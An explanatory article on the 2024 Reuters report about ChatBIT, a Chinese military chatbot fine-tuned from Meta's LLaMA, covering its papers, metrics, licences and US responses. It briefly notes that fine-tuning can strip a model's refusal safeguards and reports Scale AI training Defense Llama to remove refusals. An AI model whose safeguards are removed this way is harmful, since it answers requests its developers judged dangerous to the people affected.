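# Reuters' 2024 Report on ChatBIT, the Chinese Military Chatbot Built on Meta's Llama

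## What did Reuters report in November 2024?

ChatBIT is a Chinese chatbot for military questions, built on Llama, a family of AI models that the American company Meta lets anyone download. The six researchers who built it described it in an academic journal in mid-2024. It became international news on 1 November 2024, when the news agency Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, by James Pomfret and Jessie Pang. The article reported that leading research institutions with links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had used Llama to develop a tool with potential military applications.

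Two of the six researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's leading research body. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama prohibits military uses. The story came out during an already heated American debate over whether companies such as Meta should make their models public.

### Weights, fine-tuning and why a release is final

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. The version of Llama that ChatBIT is built on has 13 billion weights. Stored at two bytes each, as is common, they take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

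Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send their questions to an online service, where the developer can refuse a request or close an account. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini work this way, as RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted in a commentary on ChatBIT. Users of an open-weight model download the weights and run them on their own machines, offline if they like, and the developer can't see what they do. If Meta took the file off its website, existing copies would still work. Meta's only remaining control is its licence, which in this case it would have to enforce against people who work for a foreign army.

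News reports usually call such models "open source", as Reuters did. The term is unrelated to "open-source intelligence", ChatBIT's subject, which means intelligence drawn from public material such as news and websites.

Adapting an existing large model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. Developers fine-tune a general-purpose model, called the base model, by training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. A popular method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A typical table of weights in Meta's first 13-billion-weight model measures 5,120 by 5,120, or about 26 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin tables, say 5,120 by 8 and 8 by 5,120, and trains only those two tables, which contain about 82,000 numbers, or 0.3 percent as many as the original. A university group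 can manage that. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, because the safeguards in its weights can be changed like the rest of the model.

### The three papers behind the story

Reuters attributed its central claim to academic papers and analysts. Pakistan Today carried a fuller text of the story, which gives the number of papers as three. Only one of them is about ChatBIT, and it is the only one for which Reuters named PLA authors.

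That paper is Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, seven pages in the Chinese journal *National Defense Technology*. Reuters dated it to June. Three of its six authors were at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one was at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, were at separate AMS institutes, the Military Science Information Research Center and the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. (Reuters wrote of "three institutions, including two under" the AMS, but there are four if the AMS institutes count separately, and three only if the AMS counts once.) Four of the authors, including the first, worked outside the armed forces, and the only funder in the journal's record is the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a municipal fund. The authors state the military purpose plainly, but the paper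 looks more like a university project with military co-authors than a PLA procurement programme.

According to Reuters, the researchers wanted a tool to gather and process intelligence and to give reliable information for operational decisions. They wrote that they also planned to explore "strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making" in the future.

The name of the base model changed as the story circulated. In the early text, Pomfret and Pang identified it as "Llama 2 13B" and dated its release to February 2023. The Japan Times printed "an earlier Llama 2 13B", and Pakistan Today printed "an earlier Llama 13B". Meta released its first LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, and Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B in their abstract.

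The second paper came from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker that the United States has designated as a firm with ties to the PLA. Reuters reported in one sentence that two AVIC researchers had described using Llama 2 for "the training of airborne electronic warfare interference strategies". Cheung (2024), *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, gives much more detail. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published that study on the same day as the Reuters story. The AVIC paper deals with self-defence jamming, in which an aircraft sends out signals to confuse an opponent's radar. The researchers used Llama 2 to choose the broad settings for disrupting the radar, and a second program to make moment-to-moment adjustments as the opponent manoeuvred.

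That second program learned by reinforcement learning. It tried actions in a simulated air battle, received points for each under a formula the researchers had written, and shifted towards actions that earned more. Cheung reports that the total, called the reward score, rose by about 25 to 31 percent with Llama 2 in the system. He explains the increase as more successful jamming and fewer wasted actions.

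The 25 to 31 percent gain is in reward score, which measures how well a program does by its designers' formula in their simulator. It does not mean that 25 to 31 percent more radars were blinded. The percentage also depends on the scale's starting point. A rise from 100 to 128 is a gain of 28 percent, but if the designers had given every run a flat bonus of 100 points, the same behaviour would have moved the score from 200 to 228, a gain of 14 percent. The result does suggest that the language model helped the other program learn this particular game, but it doesn't show whether the game resembles a real radar. Researchers in the field are sometimes modest about this. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs*, also found that a language model often earned higher rewards in a simulated jamming contest, this one between drones, and presented the gain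 as an improvement to "simulator-side stress tests".

The AVIC work seems to be the same project that the *South China Morning Post* covered that autumn. According to a summary in The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*, the research paper appeared on 24 October, a week before the Reuters story. AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, which designed the J-20 stealth fighter, worked on the project with Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. The project was still in testing.

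The third paper, also from June 2024, is about police work and has no evident connection to the army. According to Reuters, it described Llama as already being used for "intelligence policing", processing large amounts of data to help police make better decisions. Cheung, who cites a June article on "smart policing" that is probably the same paper, is more tentative. He writes that Llama could in theory extract the important facts from reports, summarise incidents and sort them by type, leaving officers more time for emergencies. Researchers, he adds, were studying how to put this into practice, for instance in the city of Yueqing in Zhejiang province. It is hard to tell from his account whether any police force had a working Llama system in 2024.

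### What Reuters could not confirm

Reuters had solid grounds for saying that the papers exist, that their authors name Llama, and that two of those authors worked at the AMS. Anyone who reads Chinese can check the first and most important paper in the journal's public record.

The reporters knew much less about ChatBIT itself and acknowledged that they could not confirm its capabilities or computing power. They wrote that the researchers had not specified whether the model had been put into service or explained how they defined performance. The second criticism is a little unfair, since the paper's abstract lists the metrics. China's Defence Ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not reply to requests for comment. Meta and the Pentagon did, but neither offered any independent knowledge of the model.

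So everything public about ChatBIT in November 2024 came from the people who had built it. Reuters had no account from a user, no demonstration and no copy of the model. The rest of the story was context, such as an April commentary in the *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, on how AI could speed up weapons research and improve training. The commentary is good evidence of interest in AI within the PLA, but it doesn't show whether ChatBIT worked.

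### Sunny Cheung's part

Reuters quoted Sunny Cheung, an associate fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, on the meaning of the papers. He said this was the first "substantial evidence" that PLA experts had been "systematically researching and trying to leverage" open-source language models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. Jamestown published a study by Cheung the same day as the Reuters story, but it does not independently confirm the story because both drew on the same Chinese papers. The study does add references and further cases, including a paper by researchers at an institute under NORINCO, a state arms maker under US sanctions, who explored using Llama 2 to control the simulated troops in training exercises.

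The closest earlier report came in January 2024, when the South China Morning Post published *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*. It reported that scientists at the PLA's Information Engineering University had tested a military AI on two Chinese chatbots, Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark. The newspaper called this the first public confirmation that the Chinese military used commercial language models. In its account, however, Ernie and Spark were online services, and no one had downloaded or altered their weights. Baidu said that any use of its model must have been of the version "publicly available online". The January story does not contradict Cheung's claim of first evidence, which concerns open models.

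That story also shows how this kind of evidence can mislead. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 percent in Hong Kong on the next trading day. The newsletter Pekingnology then went through the Chinese paper line by line in *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* and found that it only proposed a military AI. The paper's "experiments" were three prompts and their answers, and by the newsletter's account the researchers had typed the prompts in by hand like any other user. Verdict reported in *Baidu denies involvement in Chinese military AI lab* that the *South China Morning Post* had corrected its suggestion of a direct link between the military system and Ernie. The ChatBIT paper is stronger evidence, because its researchers collected data, trained a model and published scores. But both stories began with a short article in a Chinese defence journal, written by people with good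 reason to make the work sound important.

Cheung's evidence for the word "systematically" is weak. His study covers many Chinese papers on military AI, but ChatBIT is the only model in it that he describes AMS researchers building on Llama. The jamming and simulation papers came from state companies, and the policing papers came from another part of the state. Several teams may have tried the same model within a year because of a policy, or just because it was free and good. Later research does support the general direction of his claim. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, the security company Recorded Future judged it "very likely" that the foreign models in use include Meta's, alongside several Chinese ones.

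Cheung also went further in the study than he did in his remarks to Reuters. He concluded from simulations, proposals and one comparison between chatbots that the adaptations of Llama "are improving the country's national defense capabilities". He used the word "deployed" in the heading of his section on policing and jamming, but the text describes researchers still studying both. He cited the article on smart policing, an odd source, for his statement that Chinese teams built training data from classified documents and feedback from military personnel. The study is most useful as a guide to the Chinese literature.

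### How the claim hardened

Pomfret and Pang's opening paragraph referred to "potential military applications", but the headline dropped "potential" and described an "AI model for military use". Other outlets went further. Ukrainska Pravda's *China has created an AI model for military use* (2024) attributed the work to China rather than to researchers, and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* attributed it to the military. GZERO Media's headline, *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, was closer to the evidence, though the present tense implies continuing use. Its article also repeats an error by mistakenly describing a "Llama 2" released in February 2023. The Asia Times article mostly paraphrased Reuters accurately, but a picture caption said China had "just developed a weaponized version of Meta's AI".

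The jamming paper received similar coverage. In *China's J-20 Mighty Dragon's Designer Unveils "ChatGPT Military"*, the EurAsian Times wrote that the system "brings artificial intelligence directly to the battlefield", then noted later in the article that the research was still experimental.

By the following spring, the stronger claim that ChatBIT had been used had reached the scholarly literature. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of national AI models, mentions ChatBIT alongside Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI built on Llama for US defence users. The survey states that ChatBIT "has been utilized" for open-source intelligence and for simplifying military communication. Reuters had reported only that ChatBIT's makers designed it for intelligence work, and did not specify whether anyone was using it.

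## What was ChatBIT, and how capable was it?

Zhang and colleagues wanted ChatBIT to give more reliable answers on military subjects than existing chatbots. They wrote that the language models researchers were using suffered from serious "hallucination", meaning that they produced invented facts as fluently as real ones. The team judged such models unfit for direct use in studying foreign armed forces from public sources.

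The researchers used an ordinary method, fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on a military data set they made from about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. A record in this kind of data set is usually a question with a good answer, sometimes followed by further questions. Since the records came from the internet, ChatBIT's military knowledge was probably public knowledge.

A model built this way answers from what it learned in training, which includes nothing about last week's exercises or ship movements. An analyst could paste a new report into the chat, but LLaMA-13B can take in only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, or roughly three pages of English. According to Recorded Future's summary of an August 2024 article, the *PLA Daily* argued that large models in general can work as encyclopedias but cannot replace up-to-date intelligence.

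The team probably trained ChatBIT with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains only a small addition to the original weights, though the evidence is indirect. Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper in a footnote to his passage on LoRA but doesn't explicitly say that ChatBIT used it. *大模型技术的军事应用综述*, Gao's 2024 Chinese review of military uses of large models, also explains LoRA, so the method was known in the field.

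In each pair of thin tables that LoRA adds, one starts with random numbers and the other with zeros, so their product is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like LLaMA. For each record, the training program compares the model's prediction of the next piece of the answer with the actual one and adjusts the thin tables to bring the two closer. When training ends, the researchers can add the product of each pair to the original table, which keeps the model the same size.

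One common setup adds a pair of small tables, each eight numbers wide, for each of two large tables in all 40 layers of LLaMA-13B. The added tables hold about 6.6 million trainable numbers, equal to 0.05 percent of the model's size, and fit in a 13-megabyte file.

### Which Llama it was

ChatBIT was almost certainly built on the first LLaMA, not Llama 2. The paper's abstract and the February 2023 release date in Reuters' early text both indicate this. Recorded Future, which cited the paper in a study seven months after the Reuters story, also identified the base model as "Llama 13B".

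Cheung's study contains a similar contradiction. He wrote that the 13B model "is based on Llama 2", but cited Meta's February 2023 paper and described a training corpus of one trillion tokens. Those details describe the first LLaMA-13B, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens. The distinction matters because Meta released the two models under different licences.

### Whose project it was

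The name ChatBIT apparently comes from the Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT). Researchers there were using the name before any military co-author was involved. *Evaluation on ChatGPT for Chinese Language Understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 11 data sets and ended with a short account of progress on "our ChatBIT". All five authors worked at the university's School of Computer Science. Two of them, Zhang Huaping and Li Chunjin, are the first two names on the 2024 military paper.

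The 2023 ChatBIT may have been a different model. The 2024 abstract calls ChatBIT "a new model", so the laboratory may have reused the name of a general chatbot for a military version. Either way, the project seems to have started at the university. Cheung gives the army too much credit by describing ChatBIT as the work of "researchers from AMS".

But Zhang Huaping's laboratory already had defence ties, and with his record he didn't need the AMS to suggest military or security uses for a language model. The Beijing Institute of Technology is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven Chinese universities with close ties to the arms industry. (Northwestern Polytechnical University, which worked on the jamming project, is another.) Zhang's university profile, Beijing Institute of Technology's *Huaping Zhang*, describes him as the head of its NLPIR Laboratory and the founder of a well-known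 program for splitting Chinese text into words. It lists defence research programmes among his funders and a national defence science prize, won in 2022 for work on "big data cognition and generation". He also reviews projects for the Ministry of Public Security, and he shared a Xinjiang government prize for research on "Uyghur target site content monitoring".

The funding is harder to trace. *ChatGPT Performance Evaluation on Chinese Language and Risk Measures* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2023) lists the same Beijing foundation grant as the ChatBIT paper, number 4212026. The laboratory submitted it on 13 March 2023, less than three weeks after Meta released LLaMA, so the foundation can't have awarded the grant for a model built on LLaMA. The 2023 paper also lists a second funder, the Fundamental Strengthening Program, which is probably the defence programme that appears in Zhang's profile as "National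 Defense Foundation Strengthening". Defence money had therefore probably supported the laboratory's work on chatbots by early 2023, although the ChatBIT record lists only the Beijing foundation.

Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, the two AMS researchers, are fourth and fifth of the six listed authors. Nobody outside the project knows what they contributed. They may have brought the customer's view. In November 2023, researchers at Geng's centre published an article on generative AI in defence intelligence, which Recorded Future describes at length. The obstacles they listed included a lack of language models made for defence science and technology intelligence and a shortage of text to train them on. A university laboratory with its own chatbot would have been an obvious partner.

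### What the scores measure

Zhang and colleagues tested ChatBIT against one other model, Vicuna-13B, on military questions. LMSYS, a group of researchers from four American universities and one in Abu Dhabi, had made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. ChatBIT scored higher on all four of the standard metrics the team used, by 2.3909 points on BLEU, 3.2079 on ROUGE-1, 2.2562 on ROUGE-2 and 1.5939 on ROUGE-L, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

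All four scores count the words that a model's answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Each ROUGE score usually balances the proportion of the model's answer that appears in the reference against the proportion of the reference that appears in the answer. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, combines matches of one to four consecutive words and penalizes answers that are shorter than the reference.

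An example from the laboratory's own earlier work shows the problem with this. Zhang, Li and Li asked ChatGPT to name the first Chinese woman to play in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league. The correct answer is Zheng Haixia. ChatGPT replied, in a well-formed sentence, that it was Yao Ming, a man who played in the men's league. If the reference answer is "The first Chinese woman to play in the WNBA was Zheng Haixia", two possible replies would score as follows.

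| Reply | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first Chinese woman to play in the WNBA was Yao Ming | No | 83.3 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 80.7 |
| It was Zheng Haixia | Yes | 37.5 | 28.6 | 37.5 | 0 |

The false reply shares 10 of its 12 words and 9 of its 11 word pairs with the reference. The true reply shares 3 of its 4 words, but those cover only a quarter of the reference. ROUGE-1 combines the 75 percent and the 25 percent using the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number, for a score of 37.5. The true reply scores zero on basic BLEU because no run of four words matches the reference.

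I chose the sentences to make the point, of course.

ChatBIT's lead is some evidence that it was more accurate, because over hundreds of longer answers, a model that gets more facts right will usually also share more words with the references. But most of the words in a factual answer are not the facts themselves, and the score gives "the" and "Zheng" equal weight, so an analyst can't use it to determine how often a model invents things.

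The lead was also small. If the answers were about as long as the references, 3.2 points on ROUGE-1 means one more matching word in every 31. Zhang, Li and Li found larger ROUGE-1 gaps, of 7.6 and 7.9 points, between ChatGPT and the Chinese model WeLM on two news summarisation data sets. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

ChatBIT could be expected to beat Vicuna comfortably, because its makers had trained it on military dialogues and Vicuna's had not. If the test questions came from the same collection as the training records, ChatBIT had also learned the typical wording and length of the reference answers. That would increase its word overlap with those answers even if its own were no more accurate.

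The laboratory had already used a more direct test in the March 2023 paper, where Zhang, Li and Li counted how many factual questions models answered correctly without looking anything up. On one Chinese data set, ChatGPT got 16.47 percent right and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan got 24.12 percent. The same test with military questions would have shown whether ChatBIT made up less than Vicuna did. The abstract's conclusion that ChatBIT gives "more accurate and reliable information" does not follow from the four overlap scores.

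Cheung describes two sample questions that are more relevant. One was about the United States Army Research Laboratory. ChatBIT gave what Cheung calls a comprehensive and accurate account of the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna's answer was wrong. The other was a request to explain "combat power contribution rate and combat effectiveness correlation", measures used to evaluate weapons systems. ChatBIT answered in depth, while Vicuna's answer was superficial.

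These examples suggest that the fine-tuning taught the model some military facts and vocabulary, or at least made it better at using what LLaMA already contained. But the developers chose which two answers to print. The Army Research Laboratory describes its research on its website, so an analyst could have found the same information with a search engine. Nobody has published anything on how much time ChatBIT saved analysts or how many errors it introduced into their reports, and one would need to know both to judge its military value.

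### Where "90 percent of GPT-4" came from

Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed models that were "roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's powerful ChatGPT-4". The 90% figure describes Vicuna, not ChatBIT, and comes from LMSYS's announcement post, *Vicuna* (2023). The post's title describes Vicuna as "Impressing GPT-4 with 90%* ChatGPT Quality". GPT-4 was the judge, and Vicuna was compared with ChatGPT, which at that time normally ran on an older and weaker model than GPT-4.

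LMSYS used GPT-4 to help write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and collected answers from five chatbots. It then gave GPT-4 the answers in pairs and asked it to mark each one out of ten. Vicuna's marks totaled 638, or 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693. A note marked by the asterisk in the title calls this "a fun and non-scientific evaluation". LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers on coding and mathematics.

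The 92 percent figure also shouldn't be read as a percentage of ability. Vicuna's own total ranged from 638 to 704, depending on which chatbot's answers GPT-4 graded alongside Vicuna's. The original LLaMA-13B, which wasn't trained as a chatbot and barely works as one, still got 513 marks to Vicuna's 694, or 74 percent. This makes 92 percent less remarkable than it sounds.

Cheung made the same mistake as Reuters, writing that Vicuna "allegedly achieved roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance". (He also credited Vicuna to Stanford, only one of the five universities involved.) Tom's Hardware then applied the figure to ChatBIT itself, writing in the headline of *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* that it "allegedly performs at around 90%" of OpenAI's level. In August 2023, LMSYS released a new version of Vicuna based on Llama 2, and the ChatBIT abstract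 refers to "Vicuna-13B" without specifying the version. If the team tested against the newer version, the 90 percent figure does not describe the model that ChatBIT beat.

### A drop in the ocean?

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that ChatBIT's 100,000 training records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models. She questioned what the researchers had achieved.

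Her arithmetic is right. If a record averaged 300 tokens, the whole set came to 30 million, or 0.003 percent of the trillion used to train LLaMA-13B. But she was comparing a fine-tuning set with the training data for a base model, and fine-tuning sets are always tiny by that standard. LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations, which took eight processors one day and cost around $300 on discounted cloud machines. Training LLaMA-13B itself took 135,000 processor-hours, about 700 times as much computing. The fine-tuning turned a model that was poor at conversation into one of the best open chatbots of its day. ChatBIT's set had somewhat more records than Vicuna's, though perhaps not more text, since many of Vicuna's conversations ran to several turns.

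Pineau's comparison is also awkward for Meta, because if the Chinese team added little, more of ChatBIT's ability came from Meta. ChatBIT started with LLaMA's weights, which already held everything LLaMA had learned from its trillion tokens.

Her question about "different capabilities" was better founded. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can change how a model answers, but it is less dependable for making the model know more or reason better. LMSYS warned that Vicuna was still bad at reasoning and mathematics and could not be relied on for factual accuracy. ChatBIT's makers hoped to improve accuracy using the same base model as Vicuna and much the same method.

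Cheung rated ChatBIT far higher. He said it was apparently "a powerful model" and took its BLEU and ROUGE results as signs that it accurately interpreted "nuanced military contexts", though those scores measure only word overlap and cannot show this. He also reported the developers' argument that it performed well enough to be ready for answering military questions, analysing situations and supporting operations. Two good answers and a few points of overlap are weak evidence for that. Recorded Future did not try to verify such technical claims, and warned that developers of these tools have an incentive to exaggerate. Some AMS researchers were more cautious than ChatBIT's makers. In February 2024, a group at Geng's centre warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems could have catastrophic consequences in command and control, one of the areas into which the ChatBIT team hoped to expand.

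On this evidence, Pineau was closer to the truth than Cheung, even though her main argument was weak. ChatBIT was probably a modest reference tool, better than Vicuna on military terms and institutions. Its base model was 16 months old when the paper appeared. It might have been useful to an analyst who checked its answers.

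## How did Meta and the US government respond?

In Meta's first response to the story, Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". ChatBIT did break Meta's terms, but Montgomery probably cited the wrong document. The acceptable use policy came out with Llama 2, whereas ChatBIT was almost certainly built on the first LLaMA, which had an older and stricter research licence.

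### What the licences forbid

Meta's older license is the *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*. For Llama 2, Meta split the terms between the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) and a separate list of forbidden uses, the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*.

| | First LLaMA (February 2023) | Llama 2 (July 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Non-commercial research only | Research and business, but firms with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
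| Military use | No use or modification for "military purposes" | No "military, warfare" or "espionage" uses, listed among activities that risk death or injury |
| Surveillance | Banned, including research on it | No general ban, but users may not collect sensitive personal data without the required consent |
| After a breach | The licence ends automatically | Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model |
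| Courts | San Mateo County, California | California |

The Llama 2 wording leaves a little room for argument. The ChatBIT team could say that a chatbot trained on public dialogues endangers nobody, and so falls outside a list of activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm". The first licence doesn't allow that argument, because it bars anyone, including the team's civilian members, from modifying the model for military purposes, and the team openly stated that its purpose was military.

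Nobody outside the project knows how the team got its copy. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers on 24 February 2023 and that a link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan a week later. After that, anyone could download the weights without applying. Under the licence, using the software is enough to accept its terms, but a person who took the leaked file never clicked "I Accept" and might deny that any contract exists. Meta would then have to rely on copyright, which may not cover a table of numbers that a computer produced during training.

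Meta tried to contain the leak. In a notice dated 20 March 2023, Meta (2023) asked the code-hosting site GitHub to act against material that helped people download the model, and GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. This worked because GitHub is an American company that answers copyright complaints. Meta has no such intermediary for a copy on a server in a Beijing laboratory. It could terminate the licence, win a lawsuit in California and ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment against employees of the PLA's own academy, but it still couldn't check whether they had deleted the file. No such lawsuit is publicly known.

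Cheung called the restrictions "paper tigers", and he was right where the PLA is concerned. They do matter to a company with American customers or assets, because it has something to lose if sued in California. But Meta also has to find out about a breach before it can act, and this one was visible only because the researchers published it in a journal. Outsiders know little about how developers enforce their terms. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they do so.

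Meta also made an argument that didn't depend on the licence. In a statement quoted in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024), the company said that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant, because China was investing more than a trillion dollars in technology and Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. The point about the model's age was fair, but the statement also amounted to an admission that Meta did not expect its licence to make much difference to Chinese military AI.

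### Llama for the American military

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that the US armed forces could use Llama. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making the models available to US agencies working on defence and national security and to their contractors. The partners he listed included Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. Some of the uses he described were mundane, such as helping technicians find their way through aircraft maintenance documents, but Scale AI was adapting Llama for planning operations and "identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

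Clegg mentioned neither ChatBIT nor the ban on military use in Meta's published policy. The New York Times, in a story carried by the Deccan Herald, described the move as an exception to that policy. It remained an exception, since the ban reappeared in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* the following year. Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, objected that the decision seemed to break Meta's own rules. There is no legal contradiction, since a model's owner can give one user permission that it denies to others. But the change makes it harder to interpret the ban as an objection to all military AI. Meta now chose which armed forces had permission to use Llama, but it could not stop others from using it.

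The timing invites the idea that Meta acted because of the Reuters story. The evidence is mostly against it:

- On 30 October, two days before the story, Mark Zuckerberg told investors on an earnings call that Meta (2024) was working with the public sector "to adopt Llama across the US government". He didn't mention the military.
- Scale AI had already built a military version. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024) reported on the day of Clegg's post that the company had developed it over the past year and that some military users already had it on classified networks.
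- Meyer pointed out that a couple of days is very little time to assemble so many partnerships.

The second item is the strongest. It also raises an awkward question, because Meta's public policy forbade this work in the months before the announcement. Either Meta had given Scale AI private permission, or Scale AI, a contractor in which Meta had invested, had been ignoring the policy.

The story may still have affected how or when Meta announced the decision. Two people with knowledge of the company told the New York Times that its executives worried about harsh regulation of open models, and the newspaper reported that the ChatBIT story had heightened those fears. Clegg's post seems to respond to them. He argued that American open models serve American security and that China would otherwise set the world's standard. The report preceded the announcement but did not cause the policy behind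 it, though it probably gave Meta another reason to emphasize its patriotism.

Defense Llama is also a useful comparison with ChatBIT because Scale AI built it in much the same way, from a newer model, Llama 3. Its engineers fine-tuned the model on military doctrine, humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, then trained it on examples of preferred answers to get the tone right. One aim was to remove refusals. Dan Tadross, who ran the company's federal work, told DefenseScoop that an officer whose model replies "You should seek a diplomatic solution" will slam the laptop shut. In the demonstration, Defense Llama responded to a question about which munition to use on a hardened building near a civilian site, while another commercial model declined. Scale AI chose the questions, just as ChatBIT's makers chose its two printed examples. However, DefenseScoop's reporter saw the system run, and Scale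 AI said that people in the armed forces were using it, a claim nobody has made about ChatBIT.

In November 2024 a Meta spokesperson said that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, would also have access to Llama. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Kaplan (2025) announced in September 2025 that Meta was extending access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. He wrote that Meta would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government". His post doesn't mention ChatBIT either.

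### What Meta releases now

Meta stopped publishing its best models in 2026, then partly resumed. *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article, described Muse Spark as a closed model and its launch as a turn away from the Llama strategy. On 10 August the company released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its size as 30 billion weights and its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not ban military use. The makers of the original ChatBIT broke Llama's licence, but a Chinese army laboratory could build a new version on Muse Glimmer without breaking its licence.

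Meta followed with a much larger release on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. The full model is about 63 times the size of the LLaMA behind ChatBIT. According to Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. As of late 2026, a stronger model, Muse Wonder, remains closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping it closed.

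### Congress

American politicians were worried about LLaMA long before ChatBIT became known. On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Zuckerberg about the model's leak. They warned of spam, fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy, but did not mention China or any army. As an example, they wrote that LLaMA had complied with a request to write a note from someone pretending to be the reader's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT had refused.

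The senators asked what Meta had done to track the "repurposing, and end use" of the model, and whether it had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through an online service instead of giving them the weights. Both questions were also relevant to the later ChatBIT case. The senators acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 under terms that allowed commercial use as well as research.

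The government's first comment on ChatBIT itself came from John Supple, a Pentagon spokesman, who told Pomfret and Pang that open-source models had benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep monitoring competitors' capabilities. He announced no measures. Parts of the American military were already trying out Defense Llama, which gave the Pentagon its own reason not to condemn open models.

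House Republicans reacted more sharply. Michael McCaul, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote on X that the Chinese Communist Party's use of Llama showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill to strengthen the government's power to control exports of AI systems. He and his co-sponsors had introduced the bill in May 2024, before the Chinese paper appeared, and that Congress ended without passing it.

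On 8 November, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2024), issued a statement about ChatBIT. He cited the Jamestown study rather than Reuters, and made stronger claims than either. The committee described ChatBIT as a platform "supporting" the PLA with "real-time intelligence and military decision-making". ChatBIT's makers had named command decisions only as a future aim, and no evidence showed that the PLA used the model. Moolenaar also attributed a largely university-based project to the Communist Party as a whole. He called for "a critical reassessment" of how the United States protects its technology, but proposed no law or rule.

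The case came up again in Congress on 9 April 2025, when Hawley chaired a Senate hearing with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta). She testified that the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies from 2015 in the hope of entering the Chinese market. She linked those briefings directly to the reports that China was developing military models on Llama. Meta said her testimony was false.

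Wynn-Williams was in a position to know about the company's dealings with Beijing while she worked there, but she left in 2017, about six years before the first LLaMA came out. Her account contains no evidence connecting the briefings to ChatBIT. To build it, the researchers needed only Llama's weights, which anyone could download by then.

### Why export rules do not reach published weights

Unlike Meta's licence, which is a private agreement, US export controls are public law and carry criminal penalties, but they generally do not apply to published material. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on. For example, an American engineer may need an export licence to email a controlled design to a firm in China, but if her company has lawfully posted that design on a public website, the firm can download it.

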